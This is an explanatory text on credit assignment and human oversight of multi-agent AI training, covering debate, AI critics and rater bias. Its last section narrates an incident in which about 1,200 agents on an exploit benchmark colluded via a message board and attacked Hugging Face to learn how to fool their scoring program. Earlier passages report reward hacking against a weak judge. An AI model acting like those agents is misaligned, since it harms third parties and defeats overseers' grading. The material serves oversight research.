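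Difference rewards can still work poorly when an agent doesn't know enough to act on them. In the laptop case, suppose each $6,000 order adds 3 points to the team's score and the breach subtracts 10, so the team scores −4. Without A's order there would have been no breach, and the team would have scored 3. A's difference reward is −7, and so is B's. But A receives the same instruction whether its order is half of a split purchase or an ordinary request. Suppose the delay from asking a person subtracts 1 point. If one order in 20 is half of a split, asking prevents an average loss of only half a point per order, and A will learn not to ask. If one in five is, A will learn to ask about every order, although most of those questions are unnecessary. The orchestrator knows when it is splitting a request, so it could learn to ask only then. As with decisive errors, an agent can score badly because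 it could have prevented the breach, even if it wasn't at fault.

### Shapley values

Sometimes the credits must add up to the team's total, for instance when a company divides a fixed budget among its agents. Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to assign such credits in 1953. An agent's Shapley value is the value it adds when it joins the team, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one at a time.

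| Order of joining | Agent 1 adds | Agent 2 adds | Agent 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 4.67 | 4.67 | 0.67 |

The averages add up to 10. The proofreader gets less than 1 point because in two of the six orders it arrives before there is anything to proofread.

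This may be a fairer division, but it is a riskier score to train on, because Shapley values are not always factored. Suppose Agent 1 starts repeating the main points of Agent 2's half, so that its own half makes sense alone. That half is now worth 5 points by itself, but the repetition lowers the value of the complete, proofread report from 10 to 9. Agent 1's Shapley value still rises from 4.67 to 5.17, because half of the orders credit it for what its work is worth without Agent 2, so training on Shapley values would encourage the repetition. Training on difference rewards would discourage it, because Agent 1's difference reward falls from 6 to 5.

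### What the rater would have to imagine

The team without Agent 1 never existed, so someone has to estimate $v(23)$. Difference rewards require a rater to imagine one smaller team for each agent, while Shapley values require imagining every possible smaller team.

| Agents | Imagined teams for difference rewards | Imagined teams for Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,022 |
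| 20 | 20 | 1,048,574 |

Averaging over a random sample of orders reduces the work of estimating Shapley values, but even ten difference rewards require a rater to imagine ten alternative versions of one run, which is already a lot.

The rater also has to account for C's effect on the other agents. Suppose C asks A and B to confirm every bill, and they lose an hour answering. If the rater deletes C's questions from the record but leaves the answers, the lost hour appears in both terms and cancels out, so C isn't penalized for wasting it. The rater has to imagine how A and B would have spent that hour if C had never asked.

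Raters can re-run the task without an agent to get evidence of how the team does without it, rather than imagining the result. They can do the same when looking for the cause of a failure. But each smaller team needs several runs, and someone has to judge every run.

COMA, which Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, has a neural network do the imagining. The network learns to predict $Q(s, a)$, the value the team will go on to achieve if the agents take the actions $a$ in situation $s$. Instead of removing an agent, COMA compares its action with what it usually does:

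$$A_i = Q(s, a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid o_i)\, Q(s, a_i', a_{-i})$$

Here $\pi_i(a_i' \mid o_i)$ is the chance that agent $i$ chooses action $a_i'$ after observing $o_i$. Suppose both robots go left and the table gets through, which is worth 1. Robot A goes left half the time, so its average result when B goes left is 0.5, and it scores $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. If A had gone right, it would have scored $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$. Both robots get a clear signal to match each other.

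Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on battles in the video game StarCraft, where the rewards came from the game. A company could instead use a reward model trained on raters' verdicts, but the network would also learn the raters' mistakes. The sum is impractical for agents that write text, since nobody can list every message an agent might have sent. A developer would have to compare the actual message with a few sampled alternatives.

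### Dock workers and profit shares

Economists encountered this problem before computer scientists did. *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (Alchian and Demsetz, 1972) describes two men who lift heavy cargo into trucks together. An observer can't tell from the total weight loaded in a day how much each man contributed. Alchian and Demsetz argue that this is one reason firms exist. In a firm, someone specialises in watching the workers and keeps whatever is left after paying them, which gives that person a reason to watch carefully. The human rater has a similar job, although a rater on a salary lacks that incentive.

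Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied teams whose members share everything they produce and whose individual efforts nobody can observe. Suppose each of two workers can add 10 to the output by making an effort that costs them 6. The effort is worthwhile for the team, but with equal shares a worker who makes it receives only 5 of the extra 10, and so prefers to slack. Holmström proved that no way of dividing the full output solves this problem in general. One solution is to pay each worker 10 if the output reaches 20, and nothing otherwise. If the other worker makes the effort, a worker then gains 4 by making it too and nothing by slacking. But if only one of them makes the effort, somebody outside the team has to keep the 10 produced.

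A company training AI agents can avoid Holmström's problem by giving every agent credit for the team's whole output. But that output still doesn't show which agent's behaviour made the difference, which is the problem Alchian and Demsetz described.

### Comparing whole teams

The methods so far assume that someone can give the team's work a numerical score. Raters often find it easier to say which of two runs is better, but that comparison contains even less information about each agent than a score does.

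*O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) learns from such comparisons without training a separate reward model. Each agent has a value function that estimates how good an action is given what that agent can observe. A small network adds these estimates, using weights that depend on the situation, to get a value for the team. Training adjusts the estimates and the weights until the preferred runs get higher values. Each agent then learns by copying recorded actions, giving the most weight to those taken when the team's prospects were better than usual.

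The researchers tested the method on 19 StarCraft battles, with 2,000 pairs of runs for each. No people took part. Bui and colleagues note that no preference data labelled by humans exist for teams of this kind, so they used two substitutes. A rule preferred the run from the better set of players, or GPT-4o read a description of both runs and chose one. With the rule's labels, the average win rates over the 19 battles were:

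| How the agents learned | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Each agent learned from the team preferences alone | 22.8% |
| Each agent copied the preferred runs | 25.8% |
| Equal weights for all agents' values | 32.5% |
| Learned weights (O-MAPL) | 35.1% |

Treating a verdict on the team as a verdict on each agent did worse than simple copying. Most of the improvement came from adding the agents' values together before fitting them to the preferences, and learning the weights added a little more. GPT-4o's labels gave O-MAPL a higher win rate than the rule's labels in 18 of the 19 battles. But telling strong players from weak ones is much easier than spotting a split purchase, so these results don't show how well the method would work when the judgements are hard.

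*Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also compares whole runs, either by their total rewards or with the help of a language model. It uses the comparisons to compute one training signal for the team and another for each agent.

### Comparing or judging individual agents

Raters could also say which agents did well. In *DPM*, Kang, Lee and Yun (2024) combine preferences about which of two runs was better with preferences about which agents contributed more within a run. The second kind divides the credit directly. They used a language model to avoid the cost of collecting preferences from people. In StarCraft battles where rewards were rare, the method did significantly better than the alternatives they tried.

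Ranking agents works best when they have similar jobs. A rater can say which of two soldiers fought better, but can't sensibly compare how well A ordered laptops with how well C paid for them. A ranking also can't show whether anyone did well, because some agent comes first even when the whole team does badly.

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) raise the objection about different jobs and propose giving each agent its own teacher. The teacher compares two stretches of the team's behaviour and picks the one in which its agent contributed more to the shared goal. A separate reward model learns each teacher's preferences. The method, MAGPIE, adds up the rewards from these models and trains the team on the total.

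Mu and colleagues prove that this leads to a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could improve the team's result by changing its behaviour alone. The proof assumes that a teacher prefers a change in its agent's behaviour exactly when the change is good for the team, or in other words, that the teachers' preferences are factored. It also assumes that one agent's gain is never outweighed by losses to the others. Both assumptions fail in the docking-station example if A's teacher likes quick orders.

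Even if the assumptions hold, a Nash equilibrium may not be the best outcome. Suppose the robots can carry their table past the pillar on either side, but the left is slower and earns 6 points instead of 10. If both robots are used to going left, neither can raise the score by switching alone, because the table would hit the pillar.

As a safeguard, MAGPIE penalises a reward model when its teacher prefers a stretch of behaviour with a lower estimated total for the team. But that total is the sum of the teachers' learned rewards, so if no teacher notices the time the IT staff spend on adapters, the estimate won't include it.

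The researchers tested MAGPIE on three small coordination tasks, such as agents spreading out to cover landmarks, and on a simulated phone factory with an agent at each of three stages. Handwritten rules served as the teachers. In every task, MAGPIE's results came close to those from training on the true reward. The rules made this easier because they already took the team into account. For example, the rule for the first stage of the factory depended on how many phones the whole line finished and whether the next stage was overloaded.

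MAGPIE also beat two methods that learn from preferences over whole teams. In that comparison, the researchers imitated an overloaded human by choosing the team preference at random whenever the agents' individual preferences conflicted. This shows that separate teachers help if people judge whole teams that badly, but the researchers didn't test whether people do.

### Comments from people

In *M3HF*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people for comments instead of comparisons. The agents played three chefs making salads in Overcooked, a cooking game.

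1. The agents train for a while, then the system records videos of them working together.
2. A person watches and comments in ordinary language, for example that the red chef should be in charge of fetching the onion.
3. GPT-4o works out which agents each comment is about and turns it into an extra reward. In the onion example, the red chef now scores better the closer it is to the onion.
4. The agents train on a weighted mixture of old and new rewards. If their score in the game improves, the newest reward gets more weight, and otherwise it gets less.

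Here the person divides the credit by saying what an agent should do next time, which is more useful than a number. At most five rounds of feedback were needed. On the harder salad in a divided kitchen, the full method scored an average of 102.7, compared with 68.7 without adjusting the weights and 43.1 when the comments came only at the start of training. The full method also beat standard methods on most measures in a simulated five-a-side football game. An AI model that watched the videos in place of a person was little help, because it made vague suggestions such as improving coordination.

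Wang and colleagues also tested the method with deliberately useless comments, such as praise for a failed run. The agents did only slightly worse than without comments, because the system reduced the weight of rewards that didn't raise the game score.

That protection depends on a reliable automatic score and could backfire without one. Suppose the company's automatic score measures how quickly laptops arrive, and a rater comments that the orchestrator should ask for approval before splitting a large request. Following this advice slows orders, so the score falls and the system gives the comment less weight, even though the company needed a person to provide that feedback.

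Of these five methods, only M3HF used feedback from people, and its agents played video games. Developers also train teams of language models, but often on tasks where a computer can check the result. *Stronger-MAS*, for instance, based the team reward for its two coding agents on trusted tests of the finished program.

### Runs in which only one agent changes

The runs that raters compare also limit what a reward model can learn. In the robot example, passing on the right is worth 10 points, passing on the left is worth 6, and hitting the pillar, which happens when the robots go different ways, is worth 0. If the data contain only runs in which both robots go the same way, the raters will correctly prefer passing on the right. But a reward model that gives 12 points when the robots go different ways fits those preferences just as well as one that gives 0. Training the robots with the 12-point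 model would teach them to hit the pillar.

The data need to include runs in which one robot does something different while the other carries on as usual, because more comparisons of the same kind won't help. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that examples of good teamwork are not enough to find a Nash equilibrium, and that the data should also cover each agent deviating alone.

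This requirement is much less demanding than covering everything the team could do. Ten agents with three possible actions each have $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations of actions, but one combination and every change a single agent could make to it total only 21. But data on single deviations can't reveal improvements that require two agents to change together. For example, robots that always pass on the left would seem to be doing the best they could, even if they would do better by all passing on the right.

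A company's ordinary records may contain few runs in which only one agent did something different, because copies of one model tend to behave alike. The company would have to create such runs, for instance by repeating a purchase with an orchestrator that asks for approval and leaving the other agents unchanged. These runs would also help to estimate difference rewards.

### When some of the feedback is wrong

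*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens if an attacker sees all the preference data and changes a fraction $\epsilon$ of it in any way. The results also apply to careless raters, who can do no more damage than such an attacker. Each comparison contains a separate preference for each agent, and the aim is again a Nash equilibrium. The error is the Nash gap, the sum of what each agent could gain by changing its behaviour alone.

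If the original data cover every relevant kind of behaviour well, the guaranteed limit on the error due to corruption grows roughly in proportion to $\epsilon$. If they cover only an equilibrium and the deviations of single agents from it, the guarantee is weaker, and the limit grows with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. If the company double-checks its ratings and reduces the share of bad ones from 4% to 1%, the limit falls by about three-quarters in the first case but only by half in the second. In both cases, the limit also grows with the number of agents.

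The algorithms behind these two guarantees would be too slow to run in practice. Nika and colleagues therefore give a faster one that finds a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate through a shared signal. Its error also grows with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. All three results are theorems about a simplified class of games, in which rewards are a sum of contributions from a fixed list of features.

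A small share of bad ratings can still ruin what the agents learn about a rare fault. Suppose split purchases appear in 1% of the comparisons and the raters misjudge every one of them. The agents then have no correct ratings of split purchases to learn from, even if all the other ratings are right. The theorem's limit on the error gets larger when the data contain few examples of some kind of behaviour. For a fault this rare, the limit may be too large to guarantee anything useful, however good the other ratings are.

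## Using AI systems to help raters, and testing whether the help works

If raters misjudge every split purchase, more ratings of the same quality won't help, but an AI system that points them to the right lines of the record might. AI systems can help in three ways, each of which still leaves the rater something to check. An AI reader finds and summarises evidence, and an AI critic looks for faults. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite verdicts and a judge chooses between them.

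### AI readers

An AI reader can go through every transcript in a linked episode and return a page of findings, each with a link to its source. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested such a reader on court files. Default judgments are rulings against people who never responded to a lawsuit, and reviewers must check that each file meets the legal requirements. With the AI's help, reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent over 25% less time on each requirement.

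Suppose a reader reports that the two laptop orders came from unrelated requests, and cites a line for each. The rater can read both lines in a minute or two and see whether they support the claim. Checking what the reader left out is harder. If it never opened the orchestrator's transcript, its summary may look the same as if it had read the transcript and found nothing wrong. The software should therefore list every record the reader opened. Running the reader again doesn't replace this list, because repeated runs can agree on a wrong answer, as they could with Transect's labels.

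### Critics

A critic gives the rater a list of alleged faults, and some of them will be false. *PRISM* (2026) compared AI and human reviewers of research papers. The most thorough AI reviewer found 64% of the critical flaws on a pooled list, compared with 31% for human reviewers. At least 3.6% of the flaws it reported were invalid, compared with at least 16.2% for another AI reviewer. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on code that describes computer chips, reports that they rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct code. Asking the reviewers for their reasoning before their verdict improved the results more than any other change tested.

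A critic with the same habits might object whenever two orders go to one supplier in the same week. The rater would have to trace both orders back to their requests each time, and might stop checking after twenty false alarms. The rater also can't treat a lack of objections as proof that the agents did nothing wrong, because the critic may not have seen the orchestrator's instructions.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied when a critic helps a weaker AI judge decide whether a stronger model has solved a programming or logic problem. The judge saw the stronger model's defence of its answer, either alone or with a critic's view. The critic helped with three of the five pairs of models, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong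 ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a company could easily check for both conditions before it buys a critic. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a rater may not need to read several rounds of argument.

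### A debate about the laptops

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, hoping that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. In the laptop case, Debater 1 argues that the agents kept the rule, and correctly points out that each order was for $6,000, below the limit, and that neither A nor B mentioned the other. Debater 2 argues that the agents broke the rule, and cites the line in the orchestrator's transcript that tells B to order the other half of the sales team's laptops. The rater can settle the case without searching the transcript, by opening it at that line and checking that the instruction is genuine and that B's order followed from it.

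If the purchases were separate, Debater 2 has no such line, and Debater 1 can cite two requests from different departments. The rater should see both requests before accepting that the purchases were unrelated.

Now suppose the company never logged the orchestrator's instructions. The debaters have only the transcripts of A, B and C, which are the same for a split purchase as for separate ones. Debater 1's argument is equally convincing either way, so the rater can't learn anything from its winning. The same is true if the log exists but nobody gave it to the debaters. A debate can only bring out what the debaters have seen, so the rater needs to know which records they could read, and needs "can't tell" as a possible verdict.

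Even a good citation is only as useful as the check that follows it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) states its guarantees in terms of two error rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Suppose a check passes 10% of false claims when the rater does it properly, and the rater gets 5% of checks wrong, always by passing the claim. A false claim then survives with probability

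$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.10 = 0.145$$

or about one time in seven.

### Does debate help the judge?

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge may question it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models in place of human judges on nine tasks, with 128 questions each. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every task. But the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and it isn't surprising that judges do better when they also hear the case for the right one.

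A harder test is to compare judges who see a debate with judges who answer alone. Those who saw a debate did better when the debaters could read an article that was hidden from the judge, but on other tasks the advantage was small or absent. The laptop case is more like the article tasks, because the debaters have read records that the rater hasn't.

The researchers also let the consultant choose its own side. The judge was then equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In a debate, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice.

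People have since judged debates too. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 went from 63.2% correct to 70.1% after a debate, and from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the participants started with a mistaken view of the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. Debate helped, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

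Combining the verdicts of several judges helped more. A vote weighted by each judge's confidence was right 65.3% of the time after the debate, up from 45.8% before it. Discussion among the judges after the debate didn't improve accuracy further, much as the hidden-profile experiments would suggest. Debate helped weaker AI judges less reliably than it helped people. For instance, it helped GPT-5.2 but may have made Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate.

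A debater can also win by style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. They rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, extra length or logical fallacies, or to lean on facts from its opening speech, without changing the facts of the story. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent person. They kept only rewrites that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But a debater trained to win would have an incentive to find rhetoric that works.

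This happened to an AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Training a critic at the same time largely prevented this. But in early trials the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words on each critique fixed the problem, though it sometimes cut short a useful explanation.

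### Confirmation bias and deference

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested two simple kinds of help and found no overall benefit from either. In the main experiment, 106 people each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer, did about 20 minutes of online research, and then gave a verdict. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 itself was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done just as well by accepting all its answers without doing any research.

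An earlier experiment with 192 people and an older model had similar results. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could chat with it were right 69% of the time, and people who also saw an argument for each answer were right 73% of the time.

In the main experiment, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing research, even when the answer was wrong, although their confidence rose less than when it was right. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what people already believe.

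A rater in the laptop case could easily reason the same way. Suppose an AI reader reports that the purchases were separate, and the rater reads the transcripts of A, B and C to check. Nothing in them contradicts the report, so the rater becomes more confident, even though those transcripts would look the same whether the purchases were separate or coordinated. A better check is to look where the evidence would be if the AI were wrong, which here is the orchestrator's instructions.

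Raters may also defer to the AI whenever they don't know the answer themselves. Recchia and colleagues re-examined the 2022 experiments by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a model had outperformed both the model alone and unaided people. On factual questions, people who gave wrong answers had exchanged more messages with the model than people who gave right ones. This suggests that many people answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest, and that their advantage didn't come from cross-examining it.

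Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right 75% of the time on any set of questions. Together they score

$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.75 = 82.5\%$$

This beats either of them alone, although the person caught none of the model's mistakes on the other 70% of questions. On questions where the person knows nothing, the pair scores 75%, the same as the model. A more capable model can make deference worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a longer version of the paper, cites experiments in which AI judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

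Hiding the AI's verdict can reduce deference. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini, with help from an AI fact-checker. The study focused on 280 sentences the fact-checker was unsure about. When raters saw its verdict along with its reasoning or confidence, they did worse than unaided raters on the sentences it got wrong. When they saw only its search results and quotations, they did better than unaided raters on the sentences it got right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse on those it got wrong.

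The best arrangement used the fact-checker's verdicts where it was confident and gave people the other 280 sentences along with the evidence. Over all 1,918 sentences, this was right 91.3% of the time, against 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. Dividing the work this way requires an AI whose confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. An AI that has never seen the orchestrator's transcript could be very confident that two orders were unrelated even if they were connected.

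As the raters gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence then stopped helping, and seeing the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help.

### AI judges compared with people

If AI judges agreed closely enough with people, a company might use them instead of human raters. In *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, Jung and Na (2026) of the company MPhora gave 32 AI judges different personalities and levels of expertise, then had them chat with an AI system and score it from 0 to 1. They also collected scores from 43 people over 86 conversations. A person's score differed from an AI judge's by 0.188 on average, slightly less than the 0.201 between two people. After reading the AI judges' notes, 41% of the people said the AI judges had found issues they had missed, while 19%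 said they had found issues the AI judges had missed.

Similar scores don't show that either group was right, and nobody checked whether the issues in the notes were real. The study also suggests that a panel's score stabilises well before the panel has found every issue. Eight AI judges reached 82% of the scoring reliability of all 32, but found only 42% as many distinct issues. A company looking for rare faults shouldn't stop reading just because its judges agree on a score.

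The experiments on helping people used court files, factual claims, detective stories, exam-style questions and single sentences. None asked people to judge the joint behaviour of a group of agents. Shen and colleagues compared AI and human verdicts on proposals written by teams of AI consultants, and *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge of collusion with three human raters on 36 transcripts. But those comparisons measure how well an AI agrees with people, and nobody seems to have measured whether AI help makes people better at finding joint faults.

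*Colosseum* also gives a reason not to rely on an AI judge that reads only messages. Some agents wrote plans to collude but then often chose ordinary actions. A rater alerted to such a conversation still has to check what the agents did.

### The agent score difference

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that a judge's accuracy is the wrong measure of an oversight method. In the paper's tests, one model chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time, so a judge who believed everything it said would have been over 90% accurate while providing no oversight.

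They propose measuring how much an AI gains by telling the truth. Let $p_{\text{true}}$ be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after an AI argues for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after an AI argues for that instead. The agent score difference is

$$\text{ASD} = \ln p_{\text{true}} - \ln p_{\text{false}}$$

The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their logarithms is about 0.29. A positive difference means that honesty works better than lying, and a negative one means the reverse. For a judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1, so the difference is $\ln 1 - \ln 1 = 0$.

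A small test on 100 school mathematics questions used a related scoring formula. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, a judge with no help scored 1.24, and consultancy scored less than 0.4.

A high average ASD can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose the orchestrator's transcript is missing, and the rater gives a probability of 0.8 to "the agents kept the rule" when an AI argues for it, and 0.3 to "the agents broke the rule" when an AI argues for that. For separate purchases, the ASD is $\ln(0.8/0.3) \approx 0.98$. For split purchases it is $-0.98$, so an AI that covers up the split always scores higher than one that reports it. If 5% of purchases are split, the average is still 0.88. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend that future work also look at the worst cases.

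They also acknowledge that the measure needs questions with known answers, and that a model told by experimenters which side to argue may not behave as a dishonest model would. The ASD reveals little about the judge's accuracy. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 give the same score of 0.29 as 0.8 and 0.6, although the first judge doubts the truth even after hearing an honest case for it. The ASD also doesn't count the hours people spend.

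### How to test a judging method

A company can test its own method on episodes for which it already knows the right verdict. For split purchases, the test could go like this:

1. Insert known joint faults. Give the orchestrator one $12,000 request that it will divide between A and B, and have whoever wrote the purchasing policy confirm that the result breaks the rule.
2. Add harmless lookalikes. Run the agents again with two unrelated requests that lead to the same orders, prices and payments.
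3. Hide the answers from the raters and from any AI that helps them. No rater should see both versions of an episode, because comparing them could give the answer away.
4. Assign episodes at random to raters with the new help and to unaided raters. Also record how well the company would do by accepting the AI's verdict without reading anything.
5. Count the faults missed, the false alarms and the hours of human work. Ask raters which instruction or payment revealed the fault, so that a lucky guess doesn't count as understanding.
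6. Repeat the test when the model changes or the raters have had more practice.

The inserted faults should come from changing the task, as in the first step, because telling an agent to make a mistake can leave traces in its wording. The test should also include some real faults from past audits. In *RTLReviewBench*, artificial bugs made AI reviewers look better than they were by hiding the bugs the reviewers would have missed.

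*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on records of one person's research. A researcher carried out ten projects honestly and repeated them with deliberate flaws. Then 25 auditors, with AI help, completed 104 audits, taking up to 90 minutes on each. The auditors' suspicion ratings would rank a sabotaged record above an honest one 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Fable 5.1, working without people, scored 73%. Every auditor had AI help, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done without it.

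The results below are invented. They come from an imaginary test with 100 split purchases and 100 harmless lookalikes.

| Method (invented results) | Splits missed, out of 100 | Lookalikes flagged, out of 100 | Human minutes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided raters | 60 | 10 | 40 |
| AI verdict accepted unread | 25 | 20 | 0 |
| Raters who see the AI's verdict | 27 | 18 | 15 |
| Raters who see only the AI's evidence | 30 | 5 | 25 |

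Raters who saw the AI's verdict judged 155 of the 200 episodes correctly. That was much better than unaided raters, but exactly as many as the AI judged correctly alone, so the raters' 15 minutes per episode added no accuracy overall. A company that compared them only with unaided raters would miss this. Raters who saw only the evidence judged 165 correctly. They missed five more splits than the AI, which could easily be due to chance, but they also raised far fewer false alarms, a difference that is probably real.

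Half of the test episodes contain a fault, whereas in ordinary work only one in a hundred might. Among 10,000 purchases, the AI alone would then catch 75 of the 100 splits and wrongly flag 1,980 honest purchases. Raters with the evidence would catch 70 and wrongly flag 495, but would need about 4,170 hours. The company could have them read only the 2,055 purchases that the AI flags, which would take about 860 hours. It would have to test this arrangement separately, and the raters would never see the 25 splits that the AI missed.

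## How investigators reconstructed the actions of 1,200 agents

In the summer of 2026, three investigators tried to work out what roughly 1,200 AI agents had done together at OpenAI. They did not have the answer key that a test with inserted faults provides. Two of them worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI safety. Their report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

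### The incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well an AI can exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and many agents that were stuck looked for another way to pass. On July 8, some of them discovered they could leave messages for each other in a service that OpenAI used to supply its agents with software. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

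By the time of the attack, the agents could already produce the correct answers. They could have passed by submitting them, because OpenAI hadn't set up the scoring program to read transcripts. But the agents believed that the program would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had found its answer improperly. METR concludes that most of them attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it.

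Some of this behaviour is hard to judge from one transcript. Agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the others. A rater who read only a volunteer's transcript would see the agent break its own run, and would have only the agent's claim that this helped anyone. To check that claim, the rater would also need the message board and the transcripts of the agents that read the result.

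### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited the investigators for three two-day visits, the first at the end of July. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 of free AI credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, but took no payment. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the message boards agents had used in May and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

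OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators state that, except where noted, nothing removed was important to their conclusions. They also admit that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The investigators could not read every transcript themselves, because many were millions of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one million tokens, or about 750,000 words. If each transcript were only that long, reading all 1,300 would take about 65,000 hours, more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and checked what they could.

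### Why the first transcripts weren't enough

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. It had selected these transcripts, about 285 in total, by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or internal systems. This is a sensible way to find agents that took part in an attack, but it can miss any agent whose role the searchers don't yet know about, so it is a poor way to learn what a whole group did.

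The investigators used the message board to measure how much of the transcript record was missing. The action that sent each message should appear in some agent's transcript. On the second visit, they drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent look for the sender of each. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the AI agent found the senders of only three of those. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found six.

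Three out of 15 is weak evidence, because it is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%, and the AI agent had overlooked half of the senders it could have found. OpenAI then repeated the check with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of them and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%, allowing for some that the search missed. By then the investigators had submitted two drafts, both warning that the data might be incomplete. They had asked for a broader set after the first visit, but OpenAI had said collecting it would take substantial extra time.

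For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule, selecting the ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to 13 that contained the message board's address. This gave 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, and brought the total to about 1,300. An outsider can tell that this rule mainly misses agents that communicated only elsewhere.

The investigators then repeated the check with a new sample of 100 messages. An AI agent traced 93 of them to the exact actions that sent them. It identified a likely sender for six more, mostly where part of the transcript was missing, and failed on one. METR concludes that the agents in the set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts record a bit over 90% of it. The sample supports "over 95%" but gives little support for "well over", because if the true share were exactly 95%, a sample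 of 100 would still produce a result at least this high about 4% of the time.

This check also can't detect conversations that never reached the board. The agents did communicate elsewhere. The view that little of the conversation happened off the board is based on AI searches of the transcripts and an estimate by OpenAI.

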